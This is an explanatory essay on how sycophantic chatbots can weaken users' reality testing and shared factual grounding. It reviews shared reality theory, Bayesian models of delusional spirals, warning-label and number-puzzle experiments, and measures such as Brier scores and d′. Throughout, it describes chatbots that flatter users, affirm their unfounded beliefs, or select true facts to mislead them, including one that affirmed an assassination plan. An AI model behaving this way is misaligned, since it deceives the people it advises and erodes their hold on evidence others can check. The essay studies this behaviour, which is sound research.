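# Measuring whether AI advisers weaken users' hold on shared facts

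## What does it mean to lose touch with shared facts?

People ask chatbots for advice on health, money, politics and their relationships. Much of the research on the dangers of this advice deals with false statements, called hallucinations. But a chatbot can also harm users without stating anything false, by weakening their hold on facts that other people could confirm. It can weaken their reality testing, which is the ability and willingness to check beliefs against evidence and with other people, and to give up beliefs that fail those checks. It can also weaken shared factual grounding, which consists of the facts people hold in common and the sources and methods they accept for settling factual disputes.

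In an invented but ordinary case, Anna's closest friend has cancelled three meetings in two months, all since Anna's promotion. One evening Anna describes this to a chatbot. It replies, accurately, that envy between friends is common, that envious people often withdraw rather than complain, and that three cancellations in a row would hurt most people. Anna returns to the subject most evenings for three weeks, and by the end she is certain that her friend envies her. Nobody can verify this. The friend may be envious, tired or short of money, and may not know the reason herself. When Anna's brother suggests that the friend's new job has probably exhausted her, Anna concludes that he has never understood people.

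Anyone who checked the transcripts for errors would find none. To describe what went wrong, we have to distinguish four things that people lump together when they call advice "reliable": the accuracy of the answer, the logical validity of the argument, the user's reality testing, and factual agreement between users, which is the extent to which different people give the same answers to the same factual questions, whether or not those answers are right. Any one of the four can fail while the others hold.

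Suppose a chatbot tells every visitor to a town that the last bus leaves at 23:40, when it leaves at 23:10. It advises them to leave the restaurant at 23:20, since the walk takes fifteen minutes. Only accuracy has failed here, because the advice follows logically from the stated time, the visitors all believe the same thing, and they all drop that belief when they see the posted timetable on the way to dinner.

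An argument can be invalid even when its premises and conclusion are all true. For example, someone might argue that antibiotics have no effect on viruses, and antibiotics have no effect on the common cold, so a virus causes the common cold. People agree on all three statements, and a user who doubts one can ask a pharmacist. But the conclusion does not follow from the premises, because antibiotics also have no effect on hay fever, which is not caused by a virus.

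In Anna's case, the failure is in reality testing. The replies were accurate, and their reasoning was valid as far as it went, since envy is a likely explanation if nothing else explains the cancellations. She and her friend would agree on every date and message. But Anna paid less attention to the word "if" and became less willing to hear her brother out.

Finally, two people can come to disagree about facts without either making a mistake. Two neighbours ask a chatbot what has happened to crime in their town. One has been asking about home insurance, so the chatbot gives burglary figures, which have fallen. The other has been asking about walking home at night and gets assault figures, which have risen. Both replies are correct, and each neighbour would accept the other's figures but hasn't seen them. If a pollster asks them about crime in the town, one will say it has fallen and the other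 that it has risen.

### Why a shared belief feels real

Anna's conversations contained no new information about her friend, so her growing certainty needs another explanation. Social psychology offers one that predates chatbots. In *Shared Reality*, Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine (2009) argue that people establish what is real partly by finding that others see it the same way. For example, colleagues who meet a new employee form their impressions together and feel surer of them when the others agree. When others unexpectedly disagree, as in Solomon Asch's conformity experiments of the 1950s, people become uncertain, uncomfortable and even physically agitated.

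The theory sets four conditions for a shared reality. People must have an inner state in common, such as a belief or a feeling, and not only outward behaviour. The state must be about something, such as a person, a film or a political party. The motive must be of the right sort, chiefly the wish to understand the thing or to be close to the other person. And the person must feel that their inner states match, whether or not they do. Echterhoff and colleagues give the example of a newcomer to a research lab who finds the established members arrogant and takes another newcomer's tense manner as a sign that she agrees. The first newcomer experiences a shared reality until the second explains that the members are her academic idols and make her nervous.

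Most of the evidence they review comes from an experimental design called saying-is-believing. A student reads a short essay about a man whose behaviour can be read kindly or unkindly. For example, he relies on few people, which could make him independent or aloof. The student then describes him, without giving his name, to a listener who supposedly knows him. The experimenter mentions in passing that the listener likes or dislikes the man. Students tilt their descriptions towards the listener's view. When they later try to recall the original essay, after about ten minutes in some studies and several weeks in others, their memory tilts the same way.

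The amount a student slants a description does not determine how much their memory shifts to match it. Students who slanted their descriptions for money or to amuse the listener did so even more than the others, but their memories did not shift. German students adjusted their descriptions as much for a Turkish listener as for a German one, but only the German listener's view affected what they remembered. In a study set in a company, a fellow temporary worker's view affected memory, but the view of a board member with evident expertise in judging staff did not. The effect on memory was associated with trust in the listener, including a willingness to be close to them.

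That result suggests a friendly, peer-like manner may do more to fix a belief in someone's mind than a display of expertise, which would matter for chatbots, since they offer both. But it is uncertain whether the result applies to chatbots. Participants in these experiments believed they were addressing people, and they adjusted to their audience. In a conversation with a chatbot, much of the adjustment is by the chatbot to the user.

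### Confirmation without an observer

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of an independent assessment. It arises in training, where developers tune chatbots towards responses that users rate highly and that keep them talking. This usually produces a system that goes along with the user's own views and interpretations (Nielsen and Osler, 2026, *Rethinking AI Psychosis*). Companies can reduce sycophancy, but customers may object. After a backlash against the less sycophantic GPT-5 of August 2025, OpenAI promised to make it "warmer and friendlier" (Live Science, *AI hallucinations work both ways, study shows*).

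Personalisation, by contrast, means adapting a chatbot's answers to information about the user. Developers can add a profile or past conversations to the model's input, or adjust a small number of its parameters for each user. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) defends the practice because averaging fails people with minority tastes. If 60 per cent of raters like directness and 40 per cent want careful caveats, a model trained on the average gives everyone direct answers. Gârbacea also counts filter bubbles and psychological manipulation among the real dangers of personalisation.

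Chatbot memory, which carries details from earlier conversations into later ones, is one way to personalise answers. In Anna's case, it could carry "the envious friend" from Monday's conversation into Thursday's, where the chatbot would treat the phrase as background rather than a guess. Personalisation is different from sycophancy, because a chatbot can flatter a stranger, and it can also remember that a user is a nurse and still tell her that she has the dose wrong.

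Osler (2025), in *Hallucinating with AI*, asks what happens when people think with such a system every day. She starts from distributed cognition, the theory that thinking spreads across people and the tools they rely on. Its stock example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps a museum's address in a notebook and uses it as other people use their memory. A chatbot can do the same job, in which case an error in its output becomes an error in the user's remembering. Users also experience a chatbot as a conversation partner, a "quasi-Other" in Osler's phrase, so unlike a notebook, it gives them the feeling that someone else sees the matter as they do. She compares the user to a person who hears a ringing noise and asks a partner whether they hear it too, to find out whether the sound is in the room or is only tinnitus.

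The partner's answer helps because the partner can hear for themselves. On a private quarrel, a chatbot has only the user's account. Osler describes asking Claude how to get at a huge inheritance that her mother is supposedly hiding in a Swiss vault. The response treats the story as true and suggests talking to the mother, studying Swiss law and hiring a lawyer. In Nautilus' *Why You’re More Likely to Develop AI-Psychosis than to Join a Cult* (2026), she added that even people who reinforce one another's distortions each keep their own connection to the world, which a chatbot lacks. She doubts that better design can remove the problem. Software can check the capital of France but not whether a user really has a presentation tomorrow, and a chatbot that demanded proof of every personal remark would be useless.

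Suppose a mutual acquaintance has watched the friendship closely. To use illustrative figures, she would endorse Anna's account nine times in ten if it were right and three times in ten if it were wrong. Her endorsement therefore triples the odds that Anna is right, which raises an even chance to 75 per cent. A chatbot that endorses nine accounts in ten, whether they are right or wrong, gives Anna no evidence, so its agreement should leave her confidence unchanged. If she instead gives it the same weight as the acquaintance's endorsement, and counts it as a new witness on three separate evenings, she moves from even odds to 27 to 1, or about 96 per cent.

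Osler's argument is philosophical, and she does not measure how often ordinary users mistake agreement for testimony. Her central case is extreme. Jaswant Singh Chail, who was suffering from psychosis, went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow in 2021 after a companion chatbot had affirmed his plan to kill the Queen. There is also a gap between her argument and the psychology, because shared reality theory requires the user to attribute an inner state to the other party, and many users would deny that a chatbot has one. Osler answers that people respond to chatbots as if they were others, whatever they believe on reflection. Researchers could test fairly easily whether this response is enough to create a shared reality by repeating the saying-is-believing experiment and telling half the participants that the listener is a machine.

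### Existential drift

In a separate account, Nielsen and Osler locate the harm in a slow change in a person's sense of what is real and ordinary, which they call "existential drift". This change need not involve any delusion. They developed the idea from "epistemic drift", a term that Morrin and colleagues used in work published in 2025 and 2026 to mean a gradual loss of confidence in shared reality or accepted knowledge. Nielsen and Osler find that term too narrow because it concerns only what people believe.

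The idea comes from phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies lived experience. Edmund Husserl used the word "lifeworld" for the world as people find it, already familiar, meaningful and common to everyone. On this view, the world feels objective because other people have their own perspectives on it, which supplement, correct and sometimes resist one's own. A chatbot that affirms the user but has no perspective offers company without that resistance. Anna might have no more false beliefs after her three weeks than before, but an unanswered message now looks hostile before she has thought about it, her brother's explanations sound like noise, and the evening conversation is where things make sense.

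Nielsen and Osler describe two ways users could lose touch with shared facts. Some would feel a tension between the world they share with the chatbot and the world around them. Others would notice nothing and still feel anchored, because constant affirmation hides the usual signs of isolation. Nielsen and Osler think a chatbot remains just one voice in a wider network of human relationships for most people, but they worry about those who already have weak ties to others. Cults and conspiracy groups also affirm strange views, but their members have the company of other people, which an isolated chatbot user may lack.

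Nielsen and Osler are also wary of the phrase "reality testing". In psychiatry it means the ability to tell inner states, such as wishes and fantasies, from the outer world, and the American diagnostic manual of 1980 defined "psychotic" by a gross impairment of that ability. They think this misdescribes psychosis, which they see as a weakened hold on what people ordinarily trust rather than an impaired ability to check. The criticism has less force against the everyday sense of the term. Anna is able to check but has stopped doing so, and other people can observe that.

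Existential drift is harder to observe. The paper that proposes it describes its two forms as speculative and calls for further research. When the paper was written, the literature on chatbots and psychosis consisted of case reports, anecdotes and commentaries, with no systematic studies. Self-report cannot detect the unnoticed form, because users who have drifted without feeling it would report feeling connected to the world, as would users who have not drifted.

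### Dissent and common evidence

One objection to both accounts is that "shared facts" just means majority opinion. Majorities are often wrong, and someone who disagrees may be the only person who has examined the evidence. Nielsen and Osler already concede part of this, since they accept that someone can hold idiosyncratic beliefs, even ones a chatbot introduced, and remain anchored in the common world.

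Losing touch with shared facts means becoming less open to evidence that others can also examine. That openness is worth protecting, and it can lead a person away from the consensus as easily as towards it. Suppose a bookkeeper uses a chatbot to compare her charity's ledgers, and she alone maintains that the accounts do not add up. Factual agreement in the office has gone down, but her reality testing is sound, since she can produce the ledgers, name the figure that would prove her wrong, and let an auditor decide. A colleague who sides with the majority because his chatbot has praised his instincts has weaker reality testing than she does. Echterhoff and colleagues make a related point about democracy, where how people reach agreement often matters more than the agreement itself.

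Gârbacea fears that models trained on averaged preferences spread the norms of dominant groups to billions of users. If a test counted every departure from the majority as damage, those models would get the best scores.

Part of the objection remains, because people also dispute what counts as evidence. The bookkeeper and her colleagues all accept ledgers, but in other disputes one side rejects official statistics. A researcher who tests openness by presenting those statistics has already taken a side in that dispute. A fairer test gives each person evidence of the same kind and strength for and against their view, and compares how far each piece moves them. On a question that evidence may never settle, such as the friend's motive, openness would appear mainly as modest confidence.

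### What each account asks researchers to measure

If shared reality theory is right, researchers should ask users how much they feel the chatbot shares their view of a matter and how much they trust its judgement, then test whether their later memory of the events has shifted to fit the conversation. To test Osler's argument, researchers would record a user's belief and how strongly they hold it, then have the chatbot either endorse the user's account or withhold endorsement while giving the same information. They could then see whether endorsement alone makes users more certain. It would also help to know whether users still want to hear from someone who was there.

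Belief ratings are insufficient for measuring existential drift, and may be the wrong instrument. On this account, useful evidence would come from long interviews about how ordinary life feels, from what friends and relatives observe, and from whether a person can still describe a quarrel as the other side would see it. Questionnaires may capture some of this.

Any of these measures can show a change, but not what caused it. People who brood over a quarrel, for example, tend to become more certain of their view whether or not they use a chatbot. Researchers usually address this with a randomised trial, assigning people by chance to a treatment group or a control group. This makes the groups alike on average, including in loneliness and temperament, so a later difference between them reflects either the treatment or chance, and researchers can estimate how large a difference chance alone would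 produce. The effect being measured depends on what the control group does. Comparing chatbot users with people who write in a diary measures the effect of using a chatbot at all, while comparing them with people who use a less agreeable version of the same chatbot measures the effect of sycophancy.

A gradual change also needs a longitudinal study, which measures the same people several times over days, weeks or months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports on one that followed adults in four English-speaking countries for twelve months. Loneliness seemed to lead people to use chatbots for company, and that use may in turn have made them lonelier. When influence can run in both directions, repeated measurement shows the order of events but doesn't rule out other causes, such as a divorce that leads to both loneliness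 and chatbot use. Random assignment with weeks of follow-up can separate the effect of chatbot use from the effect of loneliness and from other causes, provided that the control group can be persuaded not to use the chatbot.

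## How can a chatbot mislead people while saying only true things?

Anna became certain because she treated a chatbot's agreement as if it came from a witness. Selected facts can have the same effect. Most disputed questions have true facts on both sides, and a chatbot that reports mainly those on the user's side can lead the user to a false conclusion without making a false statement. Unlike a dishonest salesperson, a sycophantic chatbot can do this without aiming to mislead, just by agreeing with whatever the user has just said.

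*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how a chatbot could mislead people while saying only true things. It examines delusional spirals, extended exchanges in which a user and a chatbot reinforce each other's endorsement of an unfounded belief. To test whether a spiral requires a user who reasons badly, the researchers modelled a user who draws every inference correctly.

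### How the model works

The conversation is about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The user starts by giving each answer a 50 per cent chance. Each round has four steps.

1. The user voices an opinion. Her current belief sets the odds of which one, so if she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so in 70 per cent of such rounds.
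2. The chatbot draws two pieces of information that bear on the question, which we can think of as the day's headlines. It has no access to the right answer, but each headline has a three in five chance of pointing towards it.
3. The chatbot reports on one of the headlines.
4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. The next round starts from the revised belief.

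In the third step, the chatbot responds either impartially or sycophantically. If it is impartial, it chooses one of the two headlines at random, with equal odds, and reports it truthfully. If it is sycophantic, it gives whichever report, true or false, would most increase the user's belief in the opinion she has just voiced. Suppose she has expressed doubts about the flu shot. One headline says that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other that a child had a severe allergic reaction. A sycophantic chatbot reports the allergic reaction, or falsely reports that the study did find a link. The proportion of sycophantic responses, which Chandra and colleagues call π, can range from 0 to 1.

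The user's conclusions also depend on what she assumes about her source. Chandra and colleagues begin with a "naive" user, who calculates perfectly but wrongly assumes that every response is impartial.

In this model, a delusional spiral is a rise over time in the user's belief in the false answer. It counts as catastrophic if she becomes at least 99 per cent sure of that answer within 100 rounds. The chatbot supports whichever answer she voices, so its sycophancy can also push her towards the truth. If she leans slightly towards either answer, she is more likely to voice it, and the chatbot's support then makes her lean further.

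Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven values of π. With an impartial chatbot, catastrophic spirals almost never happened, and the few that did came from chance runs of misleading headlines. Spirals were significantly more common when one response in ten was sycophantic. When every response was sycophantic, half of the users ended up almost certain of the false answer, because the reports no longer carried any information about the world and the first opinion voiced determined the outcome. Users tended either to learn the truth quickly or to move away from it just as quickly.

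A chatbot that makes things up could mislead people even if it didn't tend to agree with them. To separate the two effects, Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that invented reports at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It also caused spirals, but fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every value of π above zero. Random inventions sometimes contradict the user, so they do not build on one another as sycophantic ones do.

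### Ten true facts

Chandra and colleagues tested an obvious remedy, which is to stop the chatbot from saying anything false. Their "factual" sycophant can choose which of the two headlines to report, but it must report one truthfully even if both contradict the user. For naive users, this restriction considerably reduced catastrophic spirals. But the rate still rose with π, and it was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot even when only one response in ten was sycophantic.

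A simplified example shows why. It is an illustration and not one of the paper's simulations, although it borrows their odds. Suppose a claim is false, and each available true fact has a 0.4 probability of favouring it. If the claim were true, that probability would be 0.6. A favourable fact is then 1.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A user who takes the facts at face value multiplies her odds by 1.5 for each favourable fact and divides them by 1.5 for each contrary one. Starting from even odds, she ends with

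odds = 1.5^(favourable facts − contrary facts).

An impartial chatbot that reports ten facts will, on average, report four that favour the claim and six that go against it. With that split, the odds that the claim is true become 1.5^(−2), or about 0.44, and the user's belief in it falls from 50 to about 31 per cent.

Now suppose she repeats the claim in every round, and each time the chatbot looks at two true facts and reports the more supportive one. She hears a contrary fact only when both are contrary, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so 64 per cent of the facts she hears favour the claim. Of every ten facts she hears, an average of 6.4 are now favourable and 3.6 contrary. The odds become 1.5^2.8, or about 3.1, and her belief rises to about 76 per cent.

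The chatbot doesn't have to select favourable facts in every response to have this effect. If the user keeps voicing the claim, she will hear more for it than against it once the chatbot selects in more than about 42 per cent of its responses. Below that level she still hears more against the claim, but by a smaller margin than she would without selection, so a chance run of favourable facts can more easily convince her.

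The correct view still has an advantage with the same selective chatbot. A user who states it hears support for it 84 per cent of the time, because more of the available facts support it. A chatbot that can make up facts supports both views equally well, so it does more damage to naive users.

### Warning the user

The same ten facts would have a different effect on a user who knew exactly how the chatbot selected them. She would know that favourable facts are easy to find, so each one would multiply her odds by only 1.31 instead of 1.5. A contrary fact would lower her odds much more, to 44 per cent of what they were, because she could infer that both of the available facts were contrary. After ten average facts her belief would be about 24 per cent, lower than the 31 per cent she would reach with an impartial chatbot, because she would learn something about two facts from each report.

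Real users are unlikely to know the rule this precisely. They may suspect that a chatbot is flattering them without knowing how often or on which subjects. A user who assumes that the chatbot selects half of its facts and draws the rest at random would end up at about 54 per cent, between the user who suspects nothing and the one who knows the rule.

| Chatbot | What the user assumes | Facts heard that favour the claim | Belief after ten facts |
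|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | All facts are random | 40% | 31% |
| Selective | All facts are random | 64% | 76% |
| Selective | Half are random, half selected | 64% | 54% |
| Selective | All facts are selected | 64% | 24% |

Chandra and colleagues also modelled a more capable user who, unlike the one in the third row, revises her assumption about the chatbot. This "informed" user knows how a sycophantic response is chosen but not how often the chatbot gives one. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, and after each response she updates both her answer to the question and her estimate of π. On average she learns roughly how sycophantic the chatbot is. If it is very sycophantic, she discounts what it reports and stays close to 50 per cent. If it is mostly impartial, she learns the truth.

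Warning users made catastrophic spirals much rarer. Their rate reached 50 per cent among naive users, but the charts for informed users only go up to about 1.5 per cent. With a chatbot that could fabricate, the informed user's risk was significantly above the impartial baseline when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. The risk declined when π was 0.6 or higher, because constant agreement is easy to notice.

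Unexpectedly, when the two remedies were combined, a factual sycophant was more dangerous to an informed user than one that could lie. Its effect was significant from π = 0.2 upwards. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected truths are harder to detect statistically than inventions. A chatbot that can fabricate always finds something to support the user, while a factual one sometimes has to report a contrary fact, which makes it look more impartial than it is.

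The low rates for informed users are partly mathematical. When someone with correct assumptions is 99 per cent sure, she is wrong about one time in a hundred. The model gives the informed user correct assumptions, so her rate of catastrophic error, averaged over the values of π she considers possible, cannot go much above 1 per cent whatever the chatbot does. This limit does not apply to the naive user. Most of the harm in the model therefore comes from a mistaken belief about the source, though the phrase "ideal Bayesians" in the paper's title can obscure this. Chandra and colleagues argue that small increases still matter when a billion people use these systems.

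Experiments with people suggest that both remedies are weaker in practice than in the model. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. A banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong slightly lowered their trust in it. It did not reliably make them less sure that they were in the right, though the estimates do not rule out a small benefit. A general warning also gives users much less information than the model's informed user has, because it does not explain how the chatbot selects what it reports.

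Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, told a chatbot to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate information. It raised belief by about 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 11.9 points without the accuracy restriction. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the chatbot did not argue for the theory at all. When it did, it kept about 64 per cent of its original effect, although about 6 per cent of its claims were still false. The chatbot had been told to persuade and was not simply agreeing with the user, but the result shows that mostly true statements can move people towards a false belief.

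### A test with number sequences

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tests the selection of evidence more directly. It starts with a person who has seen some data and is considering several explanations. She tells a chatbot one explanation, which she picks with a probability equal to her belief in it, and the chatbot replies with an example of the kind that explanation predicts. She mistakes the example for a new sample from the world.

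Across many such people, each kind of example turns up exactly as often as their existing beliefs would lead them to expect. Evidence like that cannot move their beliefs on average. If h is an explanation, d₀ the original data and d₁ the chatbot's example, then

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀).

The chatbot keeps giving each person examples that fit her explanation, so she grows surer of it. If 20 people in 100 start with the right explanation, about 20 will still have it at the end, but nearly everyone will be more confident. If the examples had come from the world instead, people's beliefs would have converged on the explanation that best predicts it.

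To test this, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Participants see the sequence 2-4-6 and try to work out the rule behind it. People often guess something too narrow, such as "numbers that increase by two". In this version the rule was that all three numbers are even, so another correct example, such as 8-10-12, doesn't help participants tell the narrow guess from the true rule, because it fits both.

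The 557 participants, recruited online, went through three rounds with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each round they saw a sequence, stated what they thought the rule was, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. Everyone saw 2-4-6 first, and later sequences depended on which of five versions of the chatbot they were randomly assigned.

| Version | How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule |
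|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of even numbers, whatever the participant had guessed | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To fit the true rule but break the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction on sequences, but told to praise the participant's thinking | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit both the true rule and the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| Default | No special instruction beyond running the game | 5.9% |

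Confidence moved in the opposite direction. Between the first and last rounds, it rose by an average of 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 points with the default one. It fell by 20.6 points with the disconfirming chatbot and 56.8 points with the random one. Most people in the random group never found the rule, but they learned that their guess was wrong. About 94 per cent of the default group also failed to find the rule, yet the group's average confidence rose.

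The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. The gap in discovery between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots, 8.4 against 14.1 per cent, could easily be due to chance. The fivefold gap between the default and random chatbots is much too large to be due to chance, but Batista and Griffiths did not list this comparison among their hypotheses before the study. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16.1 per cent gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8 per cent of the confirming group. Counting that share of the random group as failures would lower its discovery rate to about 25 per cent, still far above the default group's.

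Participants who received explicit praise found the rule at least as often as those with the default chatbot, so compliments were probably not what held people back. Examples that contradicted a participant's guess helped less than random examples did. Batista and Griffiths give 2-8-14 as a sequence that refutes "increases by two", but it still rises in equal steps, so a participant could give up one narrow rule and adopt another. The random examples were not chosen around anyone's guess, so they could rule out several wrong ideas at once.

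### How far the results carry over

Neither work shows how often selected facts mislead people in ordinary use. For a factual sycophant, π is how often the chatbot picks the more agreeable of two true facts. Chandra and colleagues put π at 50 to 70 per cent for real chatbots, using a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues as a rough guide. That study used medical and mathematical questions. According to Batista and Griffiths, it found sycophantic behaviour in 58.2 per cent of cases, but the models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 per cent. Neither figure measures how often a chatbot picks the more agreeable of two true facts.

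Real people may not be easier to mislead than an ideal reasoner. Chandra and colleagues describe their results as an upper limit on how well people could resist a sycophantic chatbot, and The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* infers that real people should fare worse. But the naive user in the model gives every report its full weight as evidence. Someone who half ignores chatbots, or who rarely changes her mind about anything, would be harder to mislead, even though she reasons less well. The Decoder also notes that the model reduces complex beliefs to a question with two answers, and that it is unknown how often delusional spirals occur among real users. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, found signs of mutual influence in chat logs, but those logs came from people who had already shown delusional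 thinking.

The user in the model also hears from nobody except the chatbot. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) criticises existing models in general for this, including an extension by Gallacher in which the chatbot becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied. Other sources could matter a great deal. In the ten-fact example, the naive user who reached 76 per cent would need about fourteen randomly encountered facts to return to 50 per cent, because each random fact moves her less, on average, than each selected one did.

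In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) model outside evidence explicitly. In their equations, a user's conviction reinforces itself when the chatbot's echoing, multiplied by her liking for flattery, exceeds a threshold. That threshold depends on how readily she returns to a settled view without the chatbot. Even above it, strong and authentic evidence can reverse a false conviction, but this is much harder if the chatbot picks evidence to match what she already believes, because the evidence then becomes part of the feedback. They assume that an informed user is almost unaffected by flattery, whereas Chandra and colleagues derive that such a user remains at some risk. Nobody has yet fitted either model to measurements of people's beliefs.

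The number puzzle has the opposite weakness, since it tested real people on an artificial task. The task took about five minutes, and nothing depended on the answer. In Wason's original version, participants could test a guess by proposing sequences, but here they could only wait for the next one. Batista and Griffiths also cannot say why the default chatbot behaved like the confirming one. It may have learnt from human ratings to agree, treated the participant's guess as a request for matching examples, or continued an obvious pattern. Results may also differ for opinions. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people became more confident after discussing their opinions with a chatbot, but the increase did not differ significantly between more and less sycophantic versions.

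### What an accuracy score leaves out

An accuracy test would give the impartial and the selective chatbot in the ten-fact example the same perfect score. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare the facts each chatbot reported with the facts it could have reported. Of the available facts, 40 per cent favoured the claim, but 64 per cent of those the selective chatbot reported did. Researchers can make this comparison only if they know all the available facts, which they do in a designed test but hardly ever in a real dispute.

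In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) built such pools for 160 invented decisions, with three facts in favour of each option and three against. They asked 12 model configurations for a neutral summary, then for one written on behalf of an institution with a stake in the decision, such as a university that wants more students to enrol. The models hardly ever dropped unfavourable facts. Even the largest shift in selection was equivalent to only about one fact in every eleven summaries. The models more often put the favourable facts first and described them in warmer terms, or softened the unfavourable ones, for instance by calling a maximum cost "just $8,900".

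Counting omitted facts can therefore miss much of the slant. But a model given six facts has little reason to leave any out. A chatbot answering an open question about vaccines or a friend's behaviour has to leave out nearly everything it could mention, so it has far more room to slant its answer by choosing which facts to include. The institution's goal was also fixed in advance, whereas a sycophantic chatbot follows the user's opinion.

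An accuracy score also doesn't measure how confident the user ought to be. In the example, the naive user is 76 per cent sure of a claim, but would be only 24 per cent sure if they interpreted the same facts properly. Researchers can calculate that gap only when they know how the facts were selected. If a puzzle has a right answer, as in the number-sequence experiment, they can instead compare how confident people are with how often they are correct. They can do neither for Anna's question about her friend's motives, though they could still check whether her confidence rose when she had learnt nothing new.

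A researcher who examines only the chatbot's answers also cannot work out a user's overall chance of meeting contrary evidence. Someone who asks three questions about the false claim and then stops will hear nothing against it about 26 per cent of the time from the selective chatbot, compared with about 6 per cent from the impartial one. But whether she meets that evidence elsewhere depends on what she reads, whom she talks to and whether she still listens to them.

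## What should be measured in the user?

A transcript shows what Anna and the chatbot wrote, but not how sure she became or whether she still listens to her brother. To learn that, researchers have to test her on questions with known answers, ask about her attitudes and feelings, or observe what she does. She could do well on several of these measures and still have stopped checking her beliefs, so whether a study finds the harm can depend on which measures it uses.

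### Confidence in checkable claims

The most direct method is belief tracking, which means asking the same person about the same claims repeatedly. Participants read a claim, such as "burglaries in this town fell last year", and rate how likely it is to be true from 0 to 100.

Researchers can score these ratings with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. They turn each rating into a probability, subtract 1 if the claim is true or 0 if it is false, and square the result:

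Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)².

A perfect score is 0, and someone who answers 50 every time scores 0.25. Squaring penalizes confident errors more heavily. A false claim rated at 70 adds 0.49 to the total, and one rated at 95 adds 0.90. People get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs.

The Brier score combines how much people know with their calibration, which is how closely their confidence matches how often they are right.

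| User | Right answers | Confidence in each answer | Brier score | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar | 7 of 10 | 70% | 0.21 | 0 points |
| Lena | 7 of 10 | 95% | 0.27 | +25 points |
| Priya | 8 of 10 | 95% | 0.18 | +15 points |

Lena is right as often as Omar, but her Brier score is worse than that of someone who answers 50 to every question. If she had answered like Omar before she started using a chatbot, and answered as she does now afterward, a count of right answers would show no change. Priya is overconfident but has the best Brier score because she knows one more answer than the other two. A chatbot that taught people facts while making them overconfident could therefore improve their Brier scores, so researchers should report calibration separately.

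Ten claims are too few to judge one person's calibration. A perfectly calibrated person who is 70 per cent confident in each claim would still get five or fewer right about 15 per cent of the time. Researchers need many claims per person, or averages over many people.

A good score also reflects only a person's current beliefs. A user who had memorised a chatbot's correct answers would score very well, but might have accepted wrong answers just as readily.

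Many questions people bring to chatbots have no agreed answer. For these questions, researchers can measure only how opinions and confidence change, and the result depends on how they summarise the change. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 people discussed three policy proposals, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of four versions of a chatbot. One had no special instructions, one was instructed to be mildly sycophantic, one to be strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" one to put accuracy before agreement. Participants' confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale.

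But some people became less confident, which the average didn't show. Confidence fell in 13.9 per cent of discussions with the objective version and 3.6 per cent of those with the default one. After correction for the number of tests, the difference across the four versions narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. Still, a study of overconfidence should measure how often people become less sure as well as the average change.

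The direction of an opinion change can also mislead. Participants who talked to the objective version moved towards disagreeing with the proposals, compared with the default group. Supporters could have become less supportive, or opponents more opposed. To tell these apart, researchers have to measure how each person's opinion changed from where it started.

### Discernment and general doubt

An adviser that made people doubt everything would protect them from false claims, and a badly designed test would record that as an improvement. Discernment is the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Psychologists use signal detection to separate it from a general tendency to believe or doubt. Participants accept or reject a mixture of true and false claims, and researchers calculate the share of each kind that participants accept.

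Suppose a user accepts 80 per cent of true claims and 50 per cent of false ones. After a month of warnings about misinformation, he accepts 50 per cent of true claims and 20 per cent of false ones. The table compares his results on two tests of 40 claims with those of a person who rejects every claim without reading it.

| Person | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct on 20 true and 20 false | Correct on 10 true and 30 false |
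|---|---|---|---|---|
| User before the warnings | 80% | 50% | 65% | 57.5% |
| User after the warnings | 50% | 20% | 65% | 72.5% |
| Person who rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 50% | 75% |

The user's score stays the same on the balanced test, but on the test made up mainly of false claims he seems to have become much better informed, and the person who rejects everything scores highest. A researcher who counted only the false claims people accept would also mistake rejecting more claims for being better informed.

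The usual measure of discernment is

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted),

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. It is 0 for 50 per cent, 0.84 for 80 per cent and −0.84 for 20 per cent. The user's d′ is 0.84 both before and after the warnings. What changed is his criterion, the general tendency to accept or reject, which is minus half the sum of the same two z values. It went from −0.42, a lean towards acceptance, to +0.42, an equal lean towards rejection.

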